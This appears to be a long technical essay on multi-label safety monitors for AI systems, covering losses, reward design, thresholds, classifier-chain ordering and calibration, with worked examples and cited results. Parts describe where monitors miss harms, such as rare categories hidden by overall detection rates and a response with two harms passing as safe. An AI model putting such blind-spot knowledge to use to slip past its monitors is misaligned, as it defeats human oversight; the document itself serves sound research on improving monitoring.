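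The reduction in volume is not evidence of accuracy, because Boston and colleagues do not report what share of the 243 findings deserved attention. They had also planted errors in the documents, but defects in the unfinished auditing system made runs with planted errors look the same to the monitors as clean ones.

### What one alarm can hide

The main objection to a single alarm is that its overall detection rate can hide a category that the monitor mostly misses. *HazardAuditor* reports that its monitor caught 81.3% of unsafe queries overall, including 96.5% of those involving malicious code but only 43.0% of those involving resource abuse. A rare harm is even easier to overlook. If it makes up 1% of harmful traffic, a monitor can miss every case and its overall detection rate will drop by only one percentage point.

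Operators can answer part of this objection by using one alarm for live decisions but testing the monitor on each category separately. Kang and colleagues tested Llama Guard on Instagram's rules and found that the first version had an F1 of only 0.045 on misinformation, while the fourth had 0.692. An operator can find such a weakness with a labeled test set even if the live system only blocks or allows content.

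Low category scores can also make a monitor look worse at detecting harm than it is. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* compares five models of very different sizes, all of which score near 0.40 on sensitive information. The paper attributes the models' shared weaknesses to how the categories are defined rather than to model capacity. If a monitor detects the harm but confuses two poorly separated categories, a single alarm still works.

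Live traffic is harder to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sampling unflagged ones to estimate misses. In the earlier example, the monitor misses ten harmful messages among about 990,000 that it doesn't flag. A random check of 10,000 unflagged messages would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of them. Reviewers can find more by sampling heavily just below the threshold, but they have to weight the results to match real traffic. If they check one in ten messages near the threshold and one in 1,000 elsewhere, a miss near the threshold counts as 10 and a miss elsewhere counts as 1,000. Estimating misses for each category takes far more reviews.

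Once operators find a weak category, they can lower the cutoff for that category alone and keep a single alarm. All categories share the same review time, which the extra false alarms use up, so operators again have to decide how much a miss in each category matters. Anthropic already makes one such distinction in Claude Code. A user's explicit request can justify some risky actions, but Anthropic designed the monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

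## Whether to train on the target loss or to estimate probabilities first

The decision rules so far all start from probabilities, which a monitor has to learn from labeled examples. A developer can train the monitor to estimate these probabilities and then apply the rule, which Wu and Zhu call the *decision-theoretic approach*. Or the developer can train the monitor directly to make the decisions that score best on the target loss, which they call *empirical utility maximization*.

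### What each training loss teaches

A training loss is *consistent* for a target loss if minimizing it also minimizes the target loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

Take binary cross-entropy, the loss that GLiGuard uses for each category. If a category applies with probability p and the model outputs q, the expected loss is

−p × log q − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

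This is lowest when q equals p, so the monitor learns marginal probabilities. For the worked message it would output 0.60, 0.39 and 0.39, and reporting only the categories above 1/2 minimizes expected Hamming loss. *Multi-Label Learning with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (2024) notes that training each category separately in this way is consistent only for Hamming loss, not for subset loss or the F-measure. The marginal probabilities are correct, but they don't describe how the categories occur together.

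Some losses are consistent for Hamming loss without producing probabilities. The *hinge loss* is max(0, 1 − score) if the category applies and max(0, 1 + score) if it doesn't. Its best score is +1 for any probability above 1/2 and −1 for any below. A monitor trained this way would score violence at +1 whether its probability was 0.60 or 0.99. If the operator later decides that a miss is as bad as five false alarms, they can't tell from the scores which categories have a probability above 1/6, and they need to retrain the monitor.

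Monitors that write out a list usually learn by minimizing next-token cross-entropy, in which the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability given the tokens before it. These penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the whole list's probability, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives every list its true probability. If each label set has only one written form, such a model has learned the joint distribution, such as 0.40 for "no harm" and 0.21 for violence and weapons on the worked message. Its most probable list is the best report for exact match, but generally not for Hamming loss or the F-measure.

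The monitor may not find that list, however, because most monitors save time by writing the most probable token at each step. On the worked message, a monitor that begins with a verdict would write "unsafe", which has a probability of 0.60, and then add violence and weapons. The resulting list has a probability of only 0.21, so the monitor would miss the more probable "no harm".

Training on a single category per item teaches a monitor how likely each category is to be the one recorded, rather than how likely each harm is to be present. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor from Alibaba whose first token is either "safe" or one of 28 harm categories. The probabilities of these options add up to 1, so two harms that are both certainly present must split the total between them. The monitor classes a text as unsafe only if its most likely category reaches a threshold,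 which the team set at 0.8 when testing it on model responses. Suppose a response is certain to contain both a threat and cyberbullying, and annotators record each half the time. Each category then gets 0.5, and the response passes as safe. Adding up the probabilities of all the harm categories would avoid this, because the sum is the probability of any harm.

### Whether Hamming loss and exact match conflict

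Dembczyński and colleagues assumed correct probabilities when they found the worst cases for Hamming and subset loss. Wu and Zhu analyzed direct training with a restricted class of models, which includes linear ones, to explain why training for Hamming loss can still do better on exact match when there are few labels.

They compared two training losses. One averages a per-category loss, such as the hinge loss, over all categories and stands in for Hamming loss. The other uses only the category with the largest loss and stands in for subset loss. With m categories and n training examples, and leaving out constants, the upper limits on a trained model's error are:

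| Training loss | Limit on Hamming loss | Limit on subset loss |
|---|---|---|
| average over categories | training loss + 1/√n | m × training loss + m/√n |
| worst category | training loss + √m/√n | training loss + √m/√n |

Subset loss is at most m times Hamming loss, where m is the number of categories, so training for Hamming loss also limits subset loss. The guarantee weakens as m grows. With 5 categories, the part of the limit that depends on the amount of data is 2.2 times as large as under worst-category training, and with 50 categories it is 7.1 times as large.

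These limits explain why Hamming training might do only slightly worse than worst-category training on a short list, but not why it would do better. The worst category's loss can never exceed the sum of the losses over all categories, so the limit on subset loss is never higher for worst-category training, even with five labels. Wu and Zhu's explanation also depends on the worst-category loss being harder to minimize, which they say they can support by experiment but not express formally.

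The experiments used linear models with the hinge loss on six standard datasets. The table shows the share of items with a completely correct label set.

| Dataset | Labels | Trained on the average | Trained on the worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 5 | 47.1% | 39.6% |
| Emotions | 6 | 28.8% | 24.0% |
| Scene | 6 | 62.8% | 51.5% |
| Enron | 53 | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| RCV1 subset | 101 | 7.9% | 11.1% |
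| Bibtex | 159 | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Training on the average also gave the lower Hamming loss on all six datasets. So for a taxonomy of 5 categories, a developer should start with per-category training even if exact match is the target. For 50 categories, the closest dataset is Enron, where the one-point difference is smaller than the variation between test runs. The datasets differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of labels may not be the only reason the order reverses.

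Worst-category training has a further weakness. On the worked message, its expected hinge loss is 1 if all three scores are zero and 1.2 if all three are −1, the scores that would clearly report "no harm". All zeros minimizes the expected loss on this message and on any other where no label set has a probability above 1/2. These are the only messages on which the best reports for Hamming and subset loss can differ, and the scores that minimize the training loss on them don't favor any report. Wu and Zhu left open whether worst-category training could find the most probable set, and with the hinge loss it can't.

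Methods that compare whole sets have to deal with 2ᵐ possible sets for m categories. For label powerset, the limit grows with the square root of that number, which is about 5.7 for 5 categories and 33.6 million for 50.

### Rewards for verdicts, categories and sets

Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning to train monitors directly on something close to the target loss. In the most common method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the monitor generates several answers to each item and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. This works even if the score changes in jumps, so there is no need to replace it with a smooth approximation.

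Safety monitors differ in what their training reward measures. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives its monitor 0.55 for the right safe-or-unsafe verdict and 0.45 for the right category, and scales the total down for bad formatting. Its prompt asks for only the most relevant category, even if several apply. A monitor that answers "weapons" when the reference is "violence" gets 0.55, even if the text contains both. The same paper describes an earlier monitor, RSafe, whose reward covers only the verdict and the format.

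Lin and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.5 for the verdict and 0.5 for one matching category, and a penalty of 0.2 for bad formatting, but the model they released was trained without it. *SingGuard* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026) gives 0.8 for the verdict and 0.2 for an exact match with the violated rule. The model can list several rules, one per line, but the reward has no term for a partly correct list.

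| Monitor | Verdict | Categories or rules |
|---|---|---|
| RSafe | yes | nothing |
| GSPR | 0.55 | 0.45 for one matching category |
| YuFeng-XGuard (experiment only) | 0.5 | 0.5 for one matching category |
| SingGuard | 0.8 | 0.2 for an exact match |
| AdaGuard | – | 1 for the exact list, less for overlap |

Of these five, only AdaGuard's reward pays for finding some of the harms in an item that has several.

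The exact weights seem to matter less than whether the reward includes the category at all. When Li, Zeng and colleagues varied the category's share of the reward from 20% to 100%, category accuracy stayed between 77.7% and 78.7%. With no reward for the category, it fell to 72.4%. Verdict accuracy was between 86.3% and 87.1% throughout, even with no reward for the verdict, presumably because a monitor that picks the right category usually gets the verdict right too.

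### Exact match and overlap on an item with two harms

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*, compare rewards for a monitor that can report several harms in a video. Besides exact match, they use the *Jaccard index*, the number of categories both true and reported, divided by the number that are either. The *Tversky index* adds separate weights for false alarms and misses:

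Tversky index = correct / (correct + α × false alarms + β × misses)

With both weights at 1 it equals the Jaccard index. For an item whose true set is violence and weapons, the rewards are:

| Report | Exact match | Jaccard | Tversky (α = 0.5, β = 1.5) | SingGuard's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| violence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| violence, extremism | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
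| all three | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| violence, weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the monitor writes eight answers to this item: four empty ones, three that report violence, and one that reports violence and extremism. Under exact match, all eight score 0, so no answer beats the average and the monitor learns nothing. Under Jaccard, the average is 0.23, so training makes "violence" more likely and the empty report less likely. If the monitor writes the correct set only 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Yang and colleagues found that exact match led to worse learning for this reason.

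Partial credit helps the monitor learn, but it also changes what the monitor should report when the truth is uncertain. On the worked message, the reports with the highest expected reward are:

| Reward | Best report | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| exact match | none | 0.40 |
| Jaccard | all three | 0.46 |
| SingGuard's weights | violence and one of the other two | 0.52 |

Switching from exact match to overlap therefore also moves the monitor toward broader reports, even if the developer only wanted to speed up learning. One way to avoid this is to start with an overlap reward and finish with the true target.

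Yang and colleagues use the change deliberately to reach a ratio of misses to false alarms that the developer chooses for each category. During training, a controller compares the actual ratio with the target and raises β if there are too many misses, or α if there are too many false alarms. The two weights always add up to 2. The full training raised the Jaccard index of a 7-billion-parameter model from 40.7 to 75.4 on real videos, but the starting point was the untrained model, so ordinary supervised training could account for most of that gain. An operator who later wants a different ratio has to train the model again.

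### How much reward training adds

The evidence that direct training beats supervised training is mixed. On datasets with unfamiliar policies, Li, Zeng and colleagues report a category accuracy of 79.7% for GRPO and 62.2% for supervised training alone. But only the GRPO model had first learned from 1,383 worked explanations by a stronger model. Without that preparation, GRPO reached only 56.1%, so the 17.5-point lead overstates what GRPO contributed by itself. Rewards can still help, since PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, reached 76.4% without the explanations.

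Training YuFeng-XGuard with GRPO raised F1 by about 1.5 to 5 points across eight groups of tests when the monitor generated an explanation before its decision. When it gave its decision in the first token, the change ranged from −0.3 to +1.2 points. Lin and colleagues wanted fast decisions with an adjustable threshold for each category, so they kept the supervised model.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison for items with several harms. Its monitors read a patient's profile and a prescription, then decide which of 17 risk flags apply, such as drug interactions and kidney problems. About 60% of the unsafe cases carry two or three risks. After supervised training, the team trained 12 models further with a reward based on the verdict and the flags. Exact match rose in eight models and fell in four, while macro-F1 rose in six and fell in six. The smaller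 ShieldGemma did worst. Its false-alarm rate rose from 15.4% to 40.1%, and its exact match fell from 63.2% to 55.6%.

Khosravi and colleagues also tried a supervised alternative, which taught each model to write down the evidence for a flag before setting it. In nine of the 12 models, this scored higher on exact match than training with the reward. Training on the target loss is therefore not the most reliable way to improve it, at least if better training examples are available.

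### What rewards do to probabilities

Reward training can also destroy the probabilities that a later decision rule would need. Under an exact-match reward, the expected reward on the worked message is 0.40 times the monitor's probability of writing "no harm", plus 0.21 times its probability of writing violence and weapons, and so on for the other reports. This sum is highest if the monitor always writes "no harm", so training pushes the probability of that report toward 1, although the report is right only 40% of the time. Next-token cross-entropy would have left the probability at 0.40.

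*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) confirms that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards make language models less calibrated when they answer questions. The paper's remedy is to have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and to subtract a penalty known as the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model still does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. On the worked message, it would report "no harm" with a confidence of 0.40.

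The formula needs the reward for a correct answer. With the penalty alone, answering "no harm" with an honest confidence of 0.40 would lose 0.24 on average, while giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would lose nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets. Even a sound reward yields only one probability for the whole set, so a monitor with a separate threshold for each category would need a stated confidence and a Brier penalty for each one.

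### When the model is limited or the costs change

The best argument for direct training is that real models can't fit everything. Suppose 25% of messages involve weapons, and a very small monitor can use only one of two clues:

| Clue | Messages with the clue | Weapons if present | Weapons if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| B | 10% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Clue A gives better probabilities overall, with an average cross-entropy of 0.40 against 0.51 for clue B, so a monitor trained on cross-entropy would use clue A. But neither of clue A's probabilities is above 1/2, so that monitor never reports weapons and is wrong on 25% of messages. A monitor trained directly on Hamming loss would use clue B, report weapons when that clue is present, and be wrong on 21%.

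If a miss becomes as bad as five false alarms, the threshold falls to 1/6. The monitor with clue A then flags half the messages, and its average loss is equivalent to 0.31 false alarms per message. With clue B, both probabilities are above 1/6, so the monitor flags every message and its average loss is 0.75. Direct training did better by four percentage points under the original penalties, but its loss is more than twice as high under the new ones. It suits a small monitor whose penalties are unlikely to change, while an operator who expects to adjust thresholds should train for probabilities.

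Probabilities are less useful when the definition of a category changes. A hospital that allows nudity in medical teaching can't determine from an accurate probability of "nudity" whether an image breaks its rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 265 images, nearly all of which are acceptable under some policies and not under others. Its main score counts only cases in which a monitor correctly changes its verdict when the policy changes. Six specialized monitors scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100.

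Song and colleagues' own monitor scored 72.1. They trained it partly on pairs that had the same image but different policies, one forbidding the image and one allowing it. The training loss combined cross-entropy with a penalty that applied when the score for "unsafe" wasn't higher under the forbidding policy by a set margin. This loss directly trains the monitor to follow the policy, but it doesn't fix how much weight a miss gets. A developer can therefore supply the policy as an input and still choose the threshold afterwards, if the scores are calibrated.

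The team's labeling method suggests another solution. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules turned the majority answers into a verdict for each policy. A monitor that estimated the probabilities of such facts would need only a new rule when the policy changed. But to enforce a policy that forbids nudity except in medical settings, it would need the probability of nudity without a medical setting, which can't be calculated from the separate probabilities of nudity and a medical setting alone.

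## Whether the order of categories matters

A monitor can learn how likely combinations are, such as nudity without a medical setting, by deciding the categories in sequence and basing each decision partly on the earlier ones. A *classifier chain* does this with one yes-or-no classifier per category. The first classifier gets only the message, the second gets the message and the decision about the first category, and so on. Monitors that write out a list of categories do something similar, because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. Both kinds of monitor have to put the categories in some order, even though the labels in a set have no order.

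A chain relies on the *chain rule* of probability, which breaks a joint probability into a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The rule holds for any order of the categories. In the worked message, the probability of violence and weapons without extremism is 0.21. Starting with violence gives 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.54, where 0.65 is the probability of weapons given violence, and 0.54 is the probability of no extremism given both. Starting with extremism, then weapons, then violence gives 0.61 × 0.34 × 1. Both products round to 0.21.

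The order of the categories therefore doesn't matter if the probabilities are exact and the monitor compares all label sets. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019), a review of the method, points out that real chains use estimated probabilities and almost always search only some of the label sets.

### Greedy decisions

The original and fastest way to use a chain is *greedy*. The monitor gives each category the more probable answer and never goes back. On the worked message, the result depends on the order even though the probabilities are exact:

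| Order | First decision | Second decision | Third decision | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violence, weapons, extremism | 0.60, yes | 0.65, yes | 0.46, no | violence and weapons |
| violence, extremism, weapons | 0.60, yes | 0.65, yes | 0.46, no | violence and extremism |
| weapons, violence, extremism | 0.39, no | 0.34, no | 0, no | no harm |
| weapons, extremism, violence | 0.39, no | 0.34, no | 0, no | no harm |

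The two orders that start with extremism also lead to "no harm", which is the best report for exact match. The orders that start with violence lead to a set with a probability of only 0.21. No order produces violence alone, the best report under Hamming loss, or all three harms, the best under the F-measure, so an operator can't get the right report for either measure by reordering a greedy chain.

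With exact probabilities, greedy decisions can go wrong only on ambiguous messages, where no label set has a probability above 1/2. If one set does, the answer that agrees with it at each step also has a probability above 1/2, so the monitor finds that set whatever the order of the categories.

### Searching more than one path

An exhaustive search compares every possible set of labels, which takes 16,383 classifier runs for 14 categories. *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains* (Read, Martino and Luengo, 2012) describes this as intractable beyond about ten labels.

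*Beam search* needs less computation because it keeps only the few most probable partial sets at each step. Keeping two is enough for the worked message. After violence and weapons, the two best partial sets are "neither" at 0.40 and "both" at 0.39. Adding extremism splits "both" into two sets with probabilities of 0.21 and 0.18, so the search returns "no harm".

*Monte Carlo search* samples each decision from the classifier's probabilities, repeats this many times, and reports the most probable set it found. For the worked message, each trial finds "no harm" with probability 0.40, so ten trials all miss it 0.6% of the time.

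*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classifier Chains* (Poggi and Read, 2026) compares these methods with a new one based on the kind of search used in the Go program AlphaGo. The comparison covers seven datasets and limits each method to 1,000 iterations. The table shows exact-match accuracy, with the best-ranked version of the new method in the last column.

| Dataset (labels) | Greedy | Exhaustive | Monte Carlo | New tree search |
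|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (6) | 33.1% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 34.2% |
| Scene (6) | 65.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| Flags (7) | 10.6% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Foodtruck (12) | 24.6% | 24.9% | 25.2% | 23.8% |
| Yeast (14) | 23.8% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 17.3% |
| Birds (19) | 49.8% | did not finish | 53.3% | 29.4% |
| Genbase (27) | 87.3% | did not finish | 95.7% | 12.8% |

The older Monte Carlo method had the best average rank among the nine methods, 1.57, and the new search came second with 3.57. But the new search scored lower than greedy decisions on the four datasets with the most labels, including by 74 points on Genbase. One likely reason is that it completes its trial sets by coin flips, while the older method uses the classifiers' probabilities. With 27 labels there are 134 million possible sets, so coin flips rarely produce a plausible one.

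Monte Carlo search beat greedy decisions on exact match in all seven datasets, by 0.6 to 8.4 points. On Yeast, greedy decisions got slightly more individual labels right, 81.4% against 80.9%. Poggi and Read did not vary the order of the labels, so the differences measure only the effect of greedy decisions.

### When one order is easier to learn

Even a full search can give different results for different orders if the classifiers can't learn every probability equally well. *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (Teisseyre, 2016) gives an example with one input, x, and two labels. The first label has log-odds of x. The second has log-odds of x + a if the first applies, and x otherwise.

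Logistic classifiers, whose log-odds are a straight-line function of their inputs, can learn this chain perfectly. In the reverse order, the classifier for the second label gets only x as input and has to fit a mixture of two curves. A logistic classifier can't fit that mixture exactly unless a is 0, however much data it has. Teisseyre therefore proposes choosing the order in which the classifiers fit best.

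Read, Pfahringer and colleagues describe a related case with two clues. One label applies if at least one clue is present, and another applies if exactly one is. A linear classifier can't learn the second label from the clues alone, but it can if it also gets the first label as an input. Because earlier decisions can give a weak classifier features it couldn't build itself, a chain can beat separate classifiers even under Hamming loss, where the best report needs only marginal probabilities.

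A more powerful classifier can build those features itself, so Read, Pfahringer and colleagues expect it to gain less from a chain. Most current monitors are large neural networks, so this reason to care about order should apply less to them than to the logistic classifiers in much of the literature.

### How errors spread

A classifier chain normally learns from correct earlier labels but uses its own earlier predictions when running. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier, 2019) examines how this difference harms the chain's predictions. If each decision is wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the last of 14 classifiers receives 13 correct decisions only 51% of the time. In practice, wrong inputs can also cause further errors in later decisions.

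Senge and colleagues trained chains in 500 random orders on three datasets and compared their errors with those of separate classifiers. On two of the datasets, the chains did worse from almost the first position, and the gap grew toward the end of the chain. On the third, they did better in the first positions and worse later. So a chain in random order doesn't necessarily beat separate classifiers, even when the labels depend on each other.

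Simulations gave a similar result. When labels depended strongly on each other, chains helped only up to about 15 labels. When dependence was weaker, chains did worse with as few as five. The training sets had only 50 examples, so these limits would probably be higher with more data.

One remedy is to train each classifier on predicted earlier labels instead of the correct ones. Across 11 datasets, this *nested stacking* had a significantly lower Hamming loss than the ordinary chain on eight and a significantly higher one on two. Its subset loss, however, was significantly lower on one and higher on six. An operator therefore has to know the target loss before adopting this fix.

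Senge and colleagues also tried replacing each prediction with the most similar label set in the training data. With nested stacking, this improved exact match on all 11 datasets, for example from 40.7% to 49.6% on medical texts. The method is risky for a safety monitor because it can never report a combination of harms that is absent from the training data, and it may delete a correctly detected harm to match a known set.

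Another option is to train all the classifiers in a chain jointly. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) tests this on simulated data, including a case where the chain's order is the reverse of the one that generated the labels. The jointly trained chain still beat the ordinary chain. When the labels depended only weakly on each other, both performed almost the same as separate classifiers.

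The same mismatch occurs in language models that write lists. In supervised training, the model predicts each category given the correct earlier ones, but in use it predicts from the ones it has already written. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) reports that accuracy falls from the first label the model writes to the second. Reinforcement learning of the kind used for AdaGuard reduces the mismatch because the monitor is trained on lists it wrote.

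### One set, several written lists

Written lists have a further problem, because one label set can correspond to several lists. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a monitor that outputs categories separated by commas, such as "Violence, Threat". The list "Threat, Violence" would describe the same set, but a language model gives each version its own probability. Suppose a monitor assigns these:

| Written list | Probability |
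|---|---|
| violence | 0.30 |
| violence, weapons | 0.20 |
| weapons, violence | 0.20 |
| safe | 0.20 |
| weapons | 0.10 |

The most probable list is "violence", but the most probable set is violence and weapons, whose orderings have a total probability of 0.40. Even a perfect search for the most probable list would miss the weapons category.

Splitting probability among possible orders becomes a bigger problem as the number of harms grows. Three harms have six possible orders, and four have 24. If a monitor is 60% sure that a message contains three particular harms but divides that probability evenly among the orders, each list gets only 10%. Splitting therefore favors shorter lists, and it most reduces the probability of each correct list when a message contains many harms.

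The simplest solution is to list categories in the same order throughout the training data, as AdaGuard does by following the order of the policy. Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2022) note in *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* that a model that has seen two labels in only one order gives the reverse order a probability close to zero, so nearly all of the set's probability falls on one list.

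If the order isn't fixed, the monitor can score a set of categories by adding up the probabilities of all the lists that order it differently. *Adapting RNN Sequence Prediction Model to Multi-label Set Prediction* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this sum in both training and prediction. To predict a set, the method finds the K most probable lists, converts them to sets, and searches for other orderings of each set. It then adds up the probabilities for each set and reports the set with the highest total. Training also rewards the total, so the model can use whatever order suits a particular text. The method takes up to K times as long as an ordinary search.

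*Enhancing Multi-Label Classification via Dynamic Label-Order Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on a fixed label order can memorize it so rigidly that they leave labels out. For example, if a monitor has always seen "violence" before "weapons" in training and writes "weapons" first by mistake, it is then very unlikely to add "violence", even if the message is clearly violent.

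### Ways to choose an order

Trying every order is feasible only for very short lists, since six categories have 720 orders and 14 have about 87 billion. On a dataset of music labeled with six emotions, Read, Pfahringer and colleagues found that swapping two labels near the end of the order changed accuracy considerably, while two very different orders scored about the same.

Many developers therefore use a rule of thumb, but the rules conflict. Senge and colleagues recommend putting easy labels first, so that fewer errors spread. Li, Zhang and colleagues put difficult labels first, choosing the order separately for each text, and report that this greatly outperformed earlier methods. The disagreement may arise partly because a chain decides on every label, while a model that writes a list can stop before reaching a difficult label at the end.

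Another rule is to write specific labels before general ones. Madaan and colleagues estimate from the training data which labels imply others, and put the implying labels first. In LionGuard 2, for instance, hate speech (Level 2) implies discriminatory statements (Level 1), so a monitor that wrote Level 2 first could add Level 1 with near certainty. Madaan and colleagues' models also write the number of labels before the labels. Together, the two changes improved scores by about 20% in relative terms on four datasets.

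That result may not carry over to monitors, because Madaan and colleagues removed all items with a single label, while most harmful messages in safety datasets have only one. Writing the number of harms first can also lead a greedy monitor to choose a less probable set. In the worked message, the probability that there are exactly two harms is 0.42, and the probability that there are none is 0.40. The monitor would write "2" and end up with a set whose probability is 0.21, when the empty set has a probability of 0.40.

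The best order may also vary from item to item. In *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains*, Loza Mencía, Kulessa and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car, which is easy to see by day and helps to locate its headlamps, while at night the headlamps are easier to see and help to locate the car. Their method decides the most certain label first and then updates the others. In otherwise identical models, this flexible order clearly did better than a fixed one.

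Instead of choosing one order, a monitor can average over several. *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) describes the usual method, which trains each chain with a random order on a random part of the training data and combines their predictions by voting. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues found that this gives average results, better than the worst orders but worse than the best.

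Voting label by label can also produce a set that no chain reported. If one chain reports violence and weapons, a second reports violence and extremism, and a third reports nothing, the vote returns violence alone. In the worked message, that set has probability zero. An operator who needs exact sets should instead take the vote over whole sets or average the chains' joint probabilities.

For 14 categories, the number of classifier runs per message gives a rough idea of the costs:

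| Method | Classifier runs |
|---|---|
| one greedy chain | 14 |
| beam search with five partial sets | 62 |
| most certain category first | 105 |
| ten greedy chains in random orders | 140 |
| Monte Carlo search with 1,000 trials | up to 14,000 |
| exhaustive search | 16,383 |

The third row assumes a separate run for every undecided category at each step. Beam search is the obvious first choice for a monitor that has to answer quickly. Monte Carlo search has little advantage over exhaustive search with 14 categories, but with 27 it needs at most 27,000 runs instead of 134 million.

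### A test on toxic comments

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to safety monitoring in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*. They trained five language models to label Wikipedia comments for toxicity, obscenity, insults and identity hate. They tried all 24 orders of the four labels, as well as a rule that puts the most informative label first. The table shows the share of individual labels each model got right.

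| Model | Best order | Usual order | Reversed | Most informative first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85.8% | 84.2% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 77.2% | 74.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 78.9% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 74.3% | 67.9% | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| GPT-2 | 88.6% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The best order varied by model. Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 did best with insults first, Llama 3.2 and the larger Qwen with toxicity first, and the smaller Qwen with obscenity first. An operator who changes models may therefore have to choose the order again.

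The "best order" column overstates what an operator could gain, because the best of 24 results on 1,044 test comments is partly due to luck. The rule in the last column is a fairer guide because it uses only label statistics. It beat the usual order by 1.6 points on average, but by only 0.1 points for GPT-2.

GPT-2 is the oldest model in the test, yet it had the highest scores and was the least affected by order. Yang, Feng and colleagues trained it at a learning rate 100 times that of the other models, so the others may have learned too little. But when the comments were machine-translated into Chinese, GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 69.4% with the reversed order to 79.7% with the most informative label first. Order seems to matter most when a model hasn't learned the task well, so a developer should first make sure the monitor has trained long enough.

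### Where a rare harm goes

When a rare harm comes first in a chain, the monitor decides on it from the message alone, so errors about other categories can't affect the decision. When it comes last, the decision can draw on all the other categories, but an error on a common category can make the monitor miss the rare one. Neither position is always better, even with exact probabilities. Suppose a message has no harm with probability 0.30, violence alone with 0.28, and both violence and extremism with 0.42. A greedy chain that starts with violence finds the most probable set, which is both harms. One that starts with extremism rejects it because its probability is only 0.42, then rejects violence because its probability given no extremism is 0.48, and so reports nothing. But in the worked message, starting with extremism led to the most probable set.

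Most rules for choosing an order determine the position of a rare harm without considering how serious it is:

| Rule | Usual position of a rare harm |
|---|---|
| most correlated first | near the end |
| most informative first | near the end |
| easiest first, judged by accuracy | near the start |
| easiest first, judged by F-measure | near the end |
| most certain for this message first | near the start, as a "no" |
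| specific before general | before any broader category that it implies |

*MLPTR-CC* (2026), which recommends medical tests, uses the first of these rules. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 messages, and always together with another that occurs once in ten, their correlation is only 0.095, so the rare harm would go near the end. The "most informative" rule has a similar effect. If no two texts are identical, its measure depends only on how evenly a label divides the data, and a rare label divides it very unevenly. Judged by accuracy, however, the same harm looks easy, because a classifier that never reports it is right 99.9% of the time.

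Apparently no one has published a test of whether a rare harm's position in the category order affects how often a safety monitor catches it. Yang, Feng and colleagues kept only the four most frequent labels, removed comments that had none of them, and reported accuracy averaged over the labels. A better test would train the same monitor twice, once with the rare harm first and once with it last, and compare how many cases of that harm each version catches at the same false-alarm rate. An operator could run a first version of this test without retraining on a monitor like AdaGuard, which follows the order of the policy it receives, by moving one rule from the top of the policy to the bottom.

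## What a generated list reveals about the monitor's confidence

An operator who wants a stricter threshold for one harm than for another needs a probability for each category. A monitor that outputs a list of categories doesn't include these probabilities, although its model computes a probability for every token it writes. Researchers have tried several ways to turn these token probabilities into category scores.

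### How Llama Guard writes its verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format that many of these monitors use. The prompt contains a numbered list of categories and the conversation to check. The monitor answers "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the answer is "unsafe", lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line, separated by commas. Llama Guard 3, which has 14 codes, might answer "unsafe" followed by "S1,S3", for violent crimes and sex crimes. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the same format for Llama Guard 4. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* also writes a comma-separated list, and *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that writes the violated categories after a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe.

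The overall verdict does come with a usable score. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, developers can read the probability of "unsafe" from the first token and apply a threshold to it. But the model's answers begin with blank space, according to a user's *Tutorial* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so developers have to read the probability from the first token after that space.

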